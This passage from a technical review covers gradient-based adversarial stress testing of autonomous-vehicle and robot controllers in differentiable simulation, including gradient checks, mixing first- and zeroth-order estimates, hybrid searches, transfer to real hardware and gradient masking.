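An adversary tries to raise the cost J with no particular target, which none of the fits does. The exact gradient is the safer choice for raising the simulated cost, but it can also lead the adversary to raise J by making the solver's error worse. A gripper might then drop a part only because the solver stopped before the contact forces had settled. Rerunning the failure with many more solver passes would show whether that was the cause.

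### Shortening the gradient's horizon

The standard way to limit exploding products is to truncate them. The simulator runs as usual, but the backward pass stops at some earlier step and treats the state there as a constant. *Closed-loop policy optimisation for cylinder wake control via differentiable simulation* (2026) does this while training a controller for the flow behind a cylinder. The flow continues from one window of time steps to the next, but the gradient stops at the start of each window.

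Many methods for training controllers add a critic, a neural network that estimates the cost after the window ends. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes the benefit as separating the horizon of the gradient from the length of the run. The best-known version is Short-Horizon Actor-Critic, or SHAC, whose objective *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) writes out. With J as a cost and no discount, it becomes

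J_H = c₀ + c₁ + ⋯ + c_H₋₁ + V(x_H)

where cₜ is the cost at step t, H is the length of the window and V is the critic's estimate. The gradient passes through only H steps of physics, then through the critic. *Bundled Contact Gradients* warns that such gradients can still vary sharply with individual contacts when the contact is stiff. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic* therefore chooses the length of the window from the observed dynamics.

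Lu and Chen tested four window lengths on the humanoid. With 16 steps, every training run diverged because the critic's estimates grew out of control. With 32, one of four runs collapsed. A window of 64 steps gave the best score, 0.869, while 128 steps reached 0.839 in the same training time because each update took longer. The best window covered only 1.28 seconds of motion, and Lu and Chen caution that differentiating the simulator may not help at all on tasks whose reward lies several seconds away.

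A stress test often has that structure, with one decisive event at the end. Suppose the braking example has a separate friction value for each hundredth of a second, and the gradient covers only the last 50 of the 218 braking steps. The other 168 friction values then get a slope of zero, including those at the start of braking, where ice adds the most distance. If friction is a single number for the whole road, the truncated slope of J is −1.2 instead of −23.4, which has the right sign but misses 95% of the effect.

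Truncating the gradient can also reverse its sign. The cautious controller approaches more slowly on slippery roads, so at μ = 0.7 the full slope of J is +3.4. A gradient truncated to the last half-second leaves out this effect, because the controller chooses its speed before it brakes. It includes only the direct effect of friction in that half-second, which gives a slope of −1.2. An adversary following this slope would make the road more slippery, which would at first make the test easier.

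These errors do less harm in training than in adversarial search. A controller's weights affect its actions at every step, so each window contains some information about them, whereas a scenario parameter may act only once. If another driver's lane change at step 10 forces the tested car to where it can't avoid a crash at step 190, a window over the last 50 steps gives no gradient for the lane change.

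A critic can account for the later consequences of such an early effect if the state at the end of the window already reflects it, but it misses effects that begin after the window ends. For example, if the window ends just before the car starts to brake, friction hasn't yet changed the car's position or speed. If the critic receives only those, the gradient with respect to friction is zero.

*Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* identifies this missing term exactly for system design parameters φ, which are similar to scenario parameters. Truncation with a state-only critic omits γᴴ times the average of ∂V/∂φ at the end of the window, where γ is the discount per step and H is the window length in steps. With γ = 0.99 and a 32-step window, γᴴ is still 0.72, and in a stress test without discounting it is 1.

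The study proposes a second network, W, to estimate the missing derivative. It learns from the relation

W(x) = b(x) + γ × average of W(x′)

where b(x) is the parameter's effect within one step, including the effect of the changed next state on later costs, and x′ is the next state. This adds up the later effects without multiplying a long chain of step derivatives. An adversary could use the same method, though errors in the learned networks would replace the exploding products. The networks would also need examples of how the controller behaves under dangerous conditions, which may be scarce before the search has found any failures.

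## Detecting bad gradients and combining them with other search

A bad gradient often looks normal, but a few extra rollouts expose most of the faults described so far. A tester should run them at several settings of φ, including some near the failure threshold, because gradients that are reliable in ordinary conditions can be unreliable close to a crash.

### Five checks on a gradient

Start by comparing the gradient with finite differences. With 400 parameters, checking each one separately takes 800 rollouts, but two are enough to check a random direction v. The tester runs the simulator at φ + hv and φ − hv and compares

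[J(φ + hv) − J(φ − hv)]/(2h) with ∇J(φ)·v

A few directions are enough, because an error in any parameter's slope will almost always spoil the match. The simulator has to run exactly as it will in the stress test, with the same time step and number of solver passes. Shu and colleagues applied this check to one time step of their chain of masses and springs, with the solver stopped after four passes. The derivative of those four passes agreed with finite differences to two parts in ten million. The derivative of the equation the solver was approximating had an error as large as the gradient and pointed about 79° away from it. The code for the equation's derivative contained no mistake, so testing that code alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

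Finite differences also reveal coding errors and a missing indirect path, but they miss jumps when h is tiny. For the ball that bounces in a simulator without impact times, a tiny h gives the same misleading slope of +1, while an h of 5 cm gives roughly the correct −1. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison with h as large as the steps the search will take.

The next check is to repeat the whole simulation and its gradient in double precision. If the gradient changes direction, rounding is affecting it. The horizon at which this starts has to be measured for each setup. The chain lost agreement by 80 steps in one configuration, but in another, with four solver passes per step, the cosine between the two gradients was still 0.9998 after 320 steps. Agreement rules out only rounding, because a jump or a mismatched solver derivative affects both precisions alike.

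The third check compares the variance of first- and zeroth-order gradient estimates. The tester adds Gaussian noise to φ, runs perhaps 50 rollouts, and computes both estimates from each. If the first-order estimates vary more, the cause may be stiff contact or sensitivities that grow with the horizon, and repeating the test with shorter rollouts shows at what length the problem begins. The tester also compares the averages of the two estimates, because first-order estimates can have low variance and still be wrong. With a pass/fail cost, for example, they are always zero. If the averages differ by much more than their standard errors, there is probably a jump in the cost, although noise in the zeroth-order average can hide one.

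Near-zero slopes are worth checking one parameter at a time, since a usable slope for lighting can hide a missing one for a pedestrian's position. For each suspicious zero, the tester makes a large change to that parameter and checks whether the cost changes. This finds objects that never touch, clipped commands and renderers that ignore moving edges. If the cost stays the same, the zero may be correct, or the parameter change may have been too small to bring the objects into contact.

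A final check is to take a step and see whether J rises. This takes one rollout and responds to any fault that spoils the step. But a random direction also raises J about half the time, so the size of the change matters more than its sign. For a small step α∇J, the predicted rise is α|∇J|². If the measured rise is repeatedly a small fraction of that, the gradient is inaccurate or the step is too long.

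A tester can extend this check to a whole search by comparing it with a gradient-free method given the same amount of computation. Shu and colleagues did this on 20 problems that involved fitting spring stiffnesses to a target shape. Gradient descent with the exact derivative of the run left a median of 27% of the initial error. An evolution strategy, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, left 36% with the same computation and did worse on 19 of the 20 problems. With the mismatched derivative, gradient descent left 76% and did worse than the evolution strategy every time. These were fitting problems, but a tester who ran the same comparison on J would see directly whether the gradients are worth computing.

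### Weighting two estimates by their variance

If neither estimate is clearly better, a search can mix them. Let g₁ be the first-order estimate and g₀ the zeroth-order one, with variances v₁ and v₀. The mixture is

g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀

If the two are independent, its variance is α²v₁ + (1 − α)²v₀. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives 2αv₁ = 2(1 − α)v₀, so the best weight is

α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁)

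(This α is a weight, not the step size.) The mixture then has variance v₀v₁/(v₀ + v₁), which is lower than both v₀ and v₁. The rule is called inverse-variance weighting because each estimate's weight is proportional to one over its variance.

Suppose a drone's tracking error rises with wind speed. The first-order estimate of the slope is 3.0 with a standard error of 0.8, and the zeroth-order estimate is 4.0 with a standard error of 0.4. The variances are 0.64 and 0.16, so α is 0.2 and the mixture is 3.8, with a standard error of 0.36. The zeroth-order estimate alone would need 25% more rollouts to reach the same standard error.

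Parmas and colleagues introduced total propagation, a more refined version for training controllers. It mixes the two estimates at every time step of the backward pass and passes the mixture to the preceding step. The method can therefore use the gradient through a stretch of well-behaved physics, even if that gradient would not stay usable over the entire run. They report that total propagation sometimes improved on first-order gradients by a factor of a million.

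All of this depends on knowing the variances, which a tester has to estimate from the same rollouts. That estimate can be badly wrong near a steep ramp. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, by Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, shows that if the slope is G/p with probability p and zero otherwise, its average is G and its variance is G²(1/p − 1), which grows without limit as p shrinks.

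For the braking car whose pass/fail cost has a ramp 0.001 wide, G is −0.073 and p is one in 13,700, so a single first-order sample has a variance of about 73. A zeroth-order sample has a variance of about 2.3, so the correct weight on the first-order estimate is 3%. If the tester runs 2,000 rollouts for each estimator, there is an 86% chance that no first-order rollout lands on the ramp. In that case, every first-order sample is zero, the measured variance is zero, and the rule puts 100% of the weight on the first-order estimate. The zeroth-order rollouts are then ignored, although they have a 99% chance of including a collision.

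### Two safeguards against a hidden jump

Suh and colleagues proposed limiting the weight whenever the two estimates disagree. Their method, the alpha-order batched gradient or AoBG, rests on a short argument. The error of the mixture is

g − ∇J_σ = α(g₁ − g₀) + (g₀ − ∇J_σ)

B is the length of g₁ − g₀, and ε is a bound that the error of g₀ stays within with high probability. The mixture's error is therefore at most αB + ε. The tester chooses the largest acceptable error, γ, and AoBG minimises the variance subject to αB + ε ≤ γ. It uses the inverse-variance weight if that satisfies the limit, and otherwise reduces α to (γ − ε)/B. If ε is larger than γ, there are too few samples to guarantee an error within γ, and AoBG uses the zeroth-order estimate alone.

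In the braking example, suppose g₁ is zero and g₀ is −0.08 with a standard error of 0.034. If we set ε to two standard errors, it is 0.068 (Suh and colleagues derive a more formal bound). With γ = 0.08, the first-order weight falls from 100% to 15% and the mixture is −0.068, close to the true slope of −0.073. With γ = 0.2, the limit has no effect and the mixture is zero. With γ = 0.05, AoBG gives the first-order estimate no weight.

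The result depends heavily on γ, which has the units of the gradient, so a tester has no obvious way to choose it. Onoda and colleagues needed values from 0.005 to 100 million across their tasks. They also found that AoBG drops the first-order estimate too readily when there are few samples. The bound ε widens as samples become scarce, so the method discards the estimate when its low variance would help most.

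Their replacement is the discontinuity detection composite gradient, or DDCG. It asks whether the gradients vary enough to account for the variation in the costs. For a quadratic cost with slope b and curvature L, Gaussian noise of size σ gives the costs a variance of b²σ² + L²σ⁴/2 and the gradients a variance of L²σ². The two are therefore linked:

variance of gradients = 2 × (variance of costs)/σ² − 2b²

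If the gradients vary much less than this, the cost must be changing in a way that the sampled gradients don't register, as it does at a jump. DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting only if

v₁ + ε_v ≥ 2(1 − c) × (variance of costs)/σ² − 2|ḡ₁|²

where v₁ is now the measured variance of single first-order samples, ḡ₁ is their average, ε_v allows for sampling error in v₁, and c allows the cost to depart from a quadratic. Otherwise it uses the zeroth-order estimate.

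Suppose 5 of the 2,000 braking rollouts end in a collision and all the first-order slopes are zero. Then v₁ is zero and, with σ = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.35, so the test detects the jump unless ε_v is large. The test uses only the variances of costs and gradients, which are easier to estimate than the zeroth-order gradient. On a linear toy problem with 128 parameters, AoBG's statistic needed about 65 times as many samples as DDCG's to reach the same relative precision, though this ratio does not measure search speed.

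DDCG can miss a jump in the cost, though, when the cost also has a strong smooth trend. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is negative or zero whenever the trend σ²|ḡ₁|² makes up at least 70% of the variance of the costs, so the test cannot fail. An adversary whose cost combines a steep comfort score with a small crash bonus could miss the bonus.

### Bias or variance?

Onoda and colleagues reran the 2022 experiments of Suh and colleagues with both safeguards. In the tennis task, they trained a 21-parameter controller over 200 time steps with 1,000 samples. First-order gradients and plain inverse-variance weighting stalled, while AoBG and DDCG kept improving and reached the same final performance. The methods split the same way in the friction task. When the number of samples in that task was cut from 100 to 5, AoBG got worse unless they retuned γ, but DDCG worked with c = 0.3 throughout.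 Across the optimisation tasks, any c from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same results.

In the pushing task, making the spring 100 times stiffer increased the variance of the first-order gradients but, unexpectedly, caused no detectable bias. Both safeguards therefore produced weights close to the inverse-variance ones.

They then tested three standard robot tasks: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged walker called Ant. To make bias more likely, they raised the contact stiffness by a factor of 50 for the hopper and 10 for Ant. Their method for these tasks, IVW-H, uses the spread across parallel rollouts to calculate a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and action component. It can rely on first-order gradients for some actions and zeroth-order ones for others, and needs no extra simulator runs.

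IVW-H gave the best results on Ant and improved on ordinary inverse-variance weighting on the hopper. All the methods that used first-order gradients did about equally well on the cart. AoBG never clearly beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting on either legged robot, even though Onoda and colleagues tried values of γ from 10 to a million. They conclude that variance, not bias, was the main obstacle on these tasks.

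Onoda and colleagues only partly reverse the earlier findings. Suh and colleagues had already listed stiffness and chaos as sources of variance, and Onoda and colleagues confirm that bias can defeat variance-based weighting. The two groups disagree about how often bias matters in practice. Suh and colleagues expect nearly discontinuous costs in many demanding contact tasks, and built small systems to isolate the effect. Onoda and colleagues found that bias hardly mattered on common benchmarks.

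The benchmarks are good evidence that better control of variance helps, but weaker evidence that bias was absent. The argument against bias relies on AoBG failing to improve results, and Onoda and colleagues themselves show that AoBG is a noisy detector. They did not run a separate comparison with DDCG on the robot tasks. The published pseudocode for IVW-H includes the DDCG test, although the text describes the method as working without one. Shu and colleagues sensibly conclude from the dispute that practitioners should measure the source of error on each task instead of inferring it from the presence of contact.

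### What carries over to scenario parameters

These experiments varied control inputs or a controller's weights, not the conditions that a fixed controller faces. The formulas for inverse-variance weighting, AoBG and DDCG apply unchanged if the tester adds Gaussian noise to φ, because they don't depend on what the parameters represent. But the balance between bias and variance may well differ, because an adversarial search spends more of its time near the failure boundary, where bias is more likely.

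When failures are rare, a batch of rollouts may contain no collisions. Every pass/fail cost and both gradient estimates are then zero, and DDCG detects no problem. No method of mixing the two estimates can help, because the missing information is in neither set of rollouts.

IVW-H suits scenario parameters that the adversary chooses at every time step, such as a gust or a steering command, because each choice can have its own noise and its own weight. It doesn't suit a parameter like the friction of a whole road, which is one number with one perturbation per rollout, so there are no separate steps to weight.

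Gradient errors do less lasting damage in a stress test than in training, however. A biased gradient can leave a trained controller permanently worse, but an adversarial search needs only one φ at which the controller fails, and an ordinary rollout confirms the failure. Imperfect gradients are therefore reasonable for proposing candidate values of φ, provided that another method sets the starting points and selects which candidates to keep.

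### Sampling first, gradients second

*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) gets good results from this division of labour on a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run, and the adversary varies the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01. The search is called gray-box because it needs only linear approximations of the system along each run, which the modelling software Simulink supplies. These replace Aₜ and Bₜ in reverse accumulation, so the tester doesn't have to differentiate the network by hand.

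Gradient search alone came very close to a failure but did not reach one. Starting from three constant steam flows, it reduced the margin from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004. Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined it with two global searches, random sampling and simulated annealing (a random search that sometimes accepts worse points). Gradient search took over after 50 consecutive samples in random sampling, or 30 in simulated annealing, without an improvement in the best margin.

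| Search | Trials with a failure | Mean simulations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling, then gradients | 50 of 50 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing, then gradients | 50 of 50 | 62 | 13.1 s |

The gradients made each simulation take up to about twice as long, but the combined searches still finished in about a quarter of the time limit. This is unusually direct evidence, because the search varied the conditions around a fixed, learned controller. However, it covers only one system, and the failures exceeded the pressure limits by less than 0.002 on average. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review, also describes it as unfortunate that the comparison did not include other black-box and white-box testing methods.

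*Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) separates the contributions of sampling and gradients, though its planner chooses the car's own actions instead of attacking the car. The planner samples several possible futures from a trained driving network and simulates each in Waymax. It improves the actions with a gradient step, then averages them, giving more weight to futures with a lower loss. In one task, the car has to follow a human driver's recorded path. In a harder one, it is given only its destination and must avoid collisions and stay on the road. Each search in the table samples four futures.

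| Method | Mean distance from the recorded path | Scenarios with a collision, harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.98 m | 13.8% |
| Gradients only | 0.46 m | 13.5% |
| Sampling only | 1.10 m | 6.2% |
| Both | 0.20 m | 5.1% |

On the path-following task, the loss is a squared distance, which has a useful slope everywhere, and gradients alone beat sampling alone. Sampling used a setting there that averages the futures more evenly, which may have hurt its performance. On the harder task, the loss comes from a neural network that predicts collisions and off-road driving. Those events are sparse, so the gradient provided little information and most of the improvement came from sampling. Testing should follow the same pattern, with gradients being worth the extra computation when J is a margin and sampling providing most of the improvement when J is close to pass/fail.

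An adversarial search should refine its most promising candidates separately rather than use the averaging step. If one sampled attack swerves left and another swerves right, averaging them produces an attack that drives straight ahead.

Other hybrids differ mainly in how they choose starting points. Basin-hopping, an example from Newbury and colleagues, alternates gradient search with random jumps out of local optima. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective* uses Bayesian optimisation to search the whole space and gradients to make "semi-local leaps" within it. On tasks with rigid and deformable objects, this combination did better than several methods that used only one kind of search.

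### Rejecting steps that do not help

Yaghoubi and Fainekos also guard against bad gradients within the local search. With their sign reversed so that the adversary maximises J, the rule is as follows:

1. Take a step along the gradient and run a rollout.
2. If J has risen, keep the new φ, lengthen the next step by a fixed factor and compute a new gradient.
3. If J has not risen, return to the old φ, shorten the step by the same factor and try again with the old gradient.

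Each rejected step requires only a rollout, with no backward pass. The rule also reveals a bad direction, because J does not rise however short the step becomes.

The rule can also be too strict. For the cautious controller, a gradient through the direct path alone lowers the friction from 0.7, which at first makes the test easier, so the rule rejects a step of 0.1 and every shorter one. Without the rule, six steps of 0.1 would carry the search past the safer frictions to μ = 0.1, where the car crashes. The adversary can accept occasional downhill steps, as the Langevin sampler does, while storing the worst φ found so far, or it can reject every downhill step and restart elsewhere when it gets stuck.

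### Choosing a method by cost

Random search is the baseline that every other method has to beat. Suppose a gradient search takes 100 steps from each of five starting points and at least one start succeeds. At 1.1 to 4.7 rollouts per gradient, the range Dawson and colleagues measured, the search uses as much computation as 550 to 2,350 rollouts. With 2,350 rollouts, random search would have about a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 800 rollouts.

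The table applies the same reasoning to other methods, again with 100 steps from five starts for those that use steps. The last column gives the failure rate at which random search would need as much computation as each method, based on that method's upper figure.

| Situation | Reasonable method | Cost in rollouts | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 parameters | Grid with 10 values each | up to 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
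| 20 parameters, smooth cost, no derivatives | Central differences | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Hundreds of parameters, smooth cost, stable run | First-order gradients | 550–2,350 | 1 in 800 |
| Hundreds of parameters, jumps in places | 300 random samples, then first-order gradients from the best five | 850–2,650 | 1 in 900 |
| Hundreds of parameters, long or unstable run | Mixed estimates, 50 rollouts for each estimator at every step | 52,500–142,500 | 1 in 47,500 |

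With 20 parameters and slow rollouts, Bayesian optimisation is usually a better first choice than finite differences. Mixing estimates should not be the default, for the reason given in the last row. Reusing the same rollouts for both estimators saves some computation, but shortening the run or trying CMA-ES first will often save more. If the cost function is flat almost everywhere, none of the gradient methods is worth running until the tester has found a better margin.

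Whether the saving matters depends on how long each rollout takes. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 drives, random search needs about four hours on one machine at 0.05 seconds per rollout. Gradient search needs about two minutes, but building a differentiable simulator for that one test would not be worth the effort. At one minute per rollout, random search needs 208 days and gradient search 39 hours. With 1,000 machines and the same one-minute rollouts, random search would take five hours and gradient search eight, because each gradient step has to wait for the one before. But random search would use about 5,000 machine-hours, compared with 39 for gradient search.

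## What a found failure or an empty search shows

If a gradient search ends at μ = 0.4 and the braking car collides there, one more rollout in the original simulator confirms the collision. That rollout needs no derivatives, so it doesn't matter whether the search's gradients were accurate. If the search ends without a collision, no single rollout can show that the car is safe, because it may still crash on a road the search never tried. Bad gradients therefore mainly cause missed failures, not false ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that someone defending an image classifier likewise has to show that no attack can work, since an attacker needs only one.

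False failures arise when the search never runs the original simulator. A failure found in a surrogate model or in softened physics is only a candidate until the tester reruns it in the original simulator. When Seyam and colleagues tried their surrogate attacks on the actual planners, 42 of 100 were false alarms.

### What a confirmed failure is worth

A confirmed failure matters little if its conditions almost never occur. With one parameter, their frequency is easy to judge. About one road in 740 is as slippery as μ = 0.4, but hardly any are as slippery as μ = 0.1.

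With many parameters, probability density can be a misleading measure of how plausible a failure is. Suppose φ contains 400 wind gusts, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest when every gust is zero, but ordinary weather is never that calm. The sum of the squared gusts usually lies between about 340 and 460, so a failure with a sum of 600 looks implausible. Checking the sum can still miss an implausible scenario. If all 400 gusts equal 1, the sum is exactly 400, but independent gusts would practically never all blow the same way.

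The tester also needs to know whether any controller could have avoided the failure. Even if it brakes immediately, a car travelling at 15 m/s can't stop within 35 m when μ is below about 0.328. Between 0.328 and 0.417, the half-second delay causes the collision, and a controller that reacted quickly enough would prevent it. About 96% of the collisions in ordinary use fall in that range, but a search that only maximises J moves towards the slipperiest roads, where reacting sooner can't prevent the collision.

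In more complicated scenes, the tester can run a reference controller that knows the exact state of the traffic. If it avoids the crash, a better version of the tested controller might too. If it crashes, either no controller could avoid the crash or the reference controller isn't good enough. Hanselmann and colleagues ran this check on KING's collisions and found no safe path in about a fifth of them.

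A failure may also come from a fault in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, warns that controllers trained in simulation can score well by exploiting modelling errors. An adversarial search can exploit them too, because it moves towards any error that raises J. At μ = 0.425, for example, the braking car should stop 52 cm short of the obstacle. A simulator that moves the car in steps of 0.1 s, using the speed at the start of each step, overestimates the stopping distance, so the car hits the obstacle in the simulation. With steps of 0.01 s, it stops 44 cm short. Rerunning each failure with smaller time steps and more solver passes exposes errors of this kind.

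Another check is to change φ slightly and see whether the failure persists. A collision that disappears when every parameter moves by 1% may be an artefact, and even if it isn't, it is unlikely to recur on a real road. Dawson and colleagues argue that the random noise in RADIUM's sampler automatically provides some protection against such narrow failures by keeping the search from settling on them.

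### From a learned scene to a real car

*Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) computed gradient-based attacks on a surrogate, then tested them in a separate simulator and on a model car. The surrogate is a neural radiance field, a 3D model learned from photographs that can render a scene from new viewpoints. The controller is a neural network that steers from camera images. The adversary changes the colours of objects in the scene, and a single fire hydrant has about five million colour values. The cost J is the car's total deviation from its intended path.

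The gradient passes through the renderer, the controller and the car's motion, but it leaves out how the camera image changes when the car moves. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues found that including this effect made J too jagged to be useful. They compared 50 gradient steps with 50 random colourings, first in the learned scene and then after transfer. The table shows the average deviation, which can't be compared between CARLA and the model car.

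| Test | No attack | Random, after transfer | Gradient, in learned scene | Gradient, after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 1,193 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 1,476 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 1,158 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Model car, pattern added to camera feed | 48 | 46 | 157 | 248 |
| Model car, pattern on a monitor | 48 | 47 | 157 | 76 |

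The attacks still worked in CARLA, but they caused only 28% to 45% of the extra deviation they had caused in the learned scene. A tester who reported J from the learned scene would have greatly overstated the danger. On the model car, the attack was stronger than predicted when software inserted the pattern into the camera feed. When a real monitor displayed the pattern, the car left the track only occasionally, and the results varied so much that the difference from random patterns could be chance.

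Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues made transfer easier by training the controllers themselves and including images from the learned scenes, so that the controllers wouldn't fail just because the rendering looked unfamiliar. A tester with a finished controller can't do that. The attacks on the model car were also sensitive to its starting position, so the search optimised each pattern for several positions at once. Further training on the CARLA attacks brought the controller's deviation back to about its normal level, although a new search might have found other weaknesses.

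### Failures that simulation misses

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) attacked a neural network that drives a small rover around a track in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. They used an evolutionary search to add patches of noise to the rover's camera images. From the results, they chose 30 perturbations that had driven the simulated rover off the track and 30 that had not, and tried each once on the real rover.

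About 95% of the simulated failures also occurred on the real rover, but the simulator predicted only 67% of the real failures. If the simulated failures and passes were equal in number, as planned, the real rover left the track in about 14 of the 30 cases that were safe in simulation. The perturbations came from a search designed to cause failures, so ordinary conditions would not produce such a high rate. Still, the simulated failures were much more reliable than the simulated passes. RADIUM's hardware trial supports this, since the original controller failed far more often on the real car than in simulation.

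Other recent work suggests that a failure found in simulation needs a hardware test more if it depends on lighting or texture than if it depends on another driver's path. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares simulated, mixed-reality and real driving, and attributes more of the difference in behaviour to perception than to steering and acceleration. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, consider some simulators good enough for testing planning but not cameras and other sensors.

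*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, distinguishes false alarms from the false confidence created by a simulator that is too benign. Better gradients can't prevent this false confidence. Dawson and colleagues note that RADIUM can't find failures its simulator doesn't model, such as a loose cable or a dropped data packet.

### Why an empty search proves little

A search may find nothing because it stopped at a local maximum, as happens with the cautious controller when the search starts at μ = 0.7. In that case a few restarts are enough, because about half of all starting points lead to a crash. If only one start in 100 led to a failure, five starts would miss it 95% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it.

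Dawson and Fan (2023) show how misleading a local search can be in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*. A power-grid operator chooses a dispatch, which includes how much each generator produces, and wants voltages and power to stay within limits even when transmission lines fail. On a test network with 14 nodes, Dawson and Fan alternated between searching for ten damaging outages and improving the dispatch to withstand them. The final dispatch handled all ten, but when they tested it on a million random outages, 17.7% were worse than any the search had found.

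Sixteen random outages would have had a 96% chance of exposing the problem. The optimiser had tailored the dispatch, which is not a learned controller, to the ten predicted outages, so the effect may be smaller for a controller that the search has never influenced. The same danger arises when engineers repair a controller using failures from a search and then test it with that search. After Dawson and Fan replaced local optimisation with Langevin sampling, none of the million random outages was worse than the worst predicted one.

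If a controller passes N random rollouts, with scenarios drawn independently from the scenario distribution, its simulated failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A gradient search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its scenarios are not independent draws from that distribution.

### Controllers that hide their gradients

The controller itself can also make the gradient close to zero without being robust. This is called gradient masking, and researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers. An attacker typically uses the gradient of the classifier's error to make tiny changes to an image until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely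 and the other partially.

Their three causes of useless gradients have close counterparts in simulation:

| Cause | In an image classifier | In a simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect derivatives | A non-differentiable step that cleans up the image | Clipped commands, mode switches, hard contact |
| Randomness | A random transformation of the image | Random gusts or sensor noise |
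| Very long computations | Repeated passes through a network | Long rollouts |

Suppose a car's software rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. The derivative of the rounded image is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search over street lighting never moves. The car is no safer, because a dark enough street still hides a pedestrian. The search can work if the backward pass skips the rounding, the same straight-through trick that DiffMJX uses for contact. Athalye and colleagues used this trick against several defences. They handled randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws, which also works in a stress test. Their remedy for long computations relied on a special feature of one type of defence, so it doesn't help with long rollouts in general.

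They also list five signs of masking:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than gradient attacks.
- Random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it can change the input without limit.

A useful way to test the search is to run it on a parameter range that the tester knows contains a failure. If the allowed friction extends almost to zero, for instance, the ordinary braking car must crash somewhere, so a search that reports no failure isn't working. An empty search over lighting conditions wouldn't show this for a controller that uses only a laser scanner, because changes in lighting may never affect it.

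Gradients may still be unsound when none of these signs appear. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as conclusive, especially for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

The comparison with image classifiers is limited because a stress test involves a simulator, which can make the gradient unreliable even if the controller is smooth. Black-box checks are also more informative in a stress test. Random changes too small for a person to notice rarely fool an image classifier, whereas random search found collisions in two-thirds of KING's scenarios.

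Gradient masking could become more common if engineers retrain controllers against gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues mention image classifiers that learned to make their gradients point the wrong way. A controller might learn to do the same, so the test after retraining should include a search that doesn't use gradients.

### Attacks tuned on another controller

An attack that works well on one controller may be badly tuned for another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested this on simulated robots, using adversaries that were neural networks trained to alter the robot's sensor readings slightly. They trained one type of adversary with 432 combinations of settings against each of six controllers. They then listed the strongest 5% for each controller, about 22 combinations, and found that the six lists barely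 overlapped. A tester who reused an adversary tuned on a different controller would probably miss the strongest attacks and overestimate robustness.

The result also depends on the type of attack. One controller for a two-legged walker scored about 5,800 when undisturbed. The strongest of 600 adversaries of one type reduced its score to 4,700, while the strongest of 432 of another type reduced it to 1,600. In one comparison of five controllers, the one with the best average score still failed catastrophically against some attacks. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lowest score and the average over the worst few percent of attacks.

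These adversaries changed sensor readings and didn't follow gradients of scenario parameters, so the finding applies to gradient search only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because gradient search also depends on settings, such as the weights in J and the step size. KING, for example, did much worse when researchers moved it to another simulator with recorded traffic. To compare two controllers fairly, the tester should retune the search for each and give both the same budget. Retuning need not take hundreds of attempts, since for one type of adversary Andam and colleagues came close to the strongest attack with 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings.

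### Recovering a failure rate

The share of adversarial rollouts that fail isn't the controller's failure rate, but importance weights can recover that rate if the tester knows the density q(φ) from which the search drew its scenarios. The failure rate is the integral of p(φ) over all failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(φ) leaves it unchanged and gives an estimate from N draws:

P ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [p(φᵢ)/q(φᵢ)] × failᵢ

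Here failᵢ is 1 if rollout i fails and 0 otherwise.

For the braking car, suppose q is a normal distribution centred on 0.417 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and four draws give frictions of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The first two rollouts end in collisions, so the raw failure rate is 50%. Their weights are 0.0007 and 0.0113, and the weighted estimate is 0.0030. With so few rollouts, this estimate is close to the true rate of 0.0023 only by luck.

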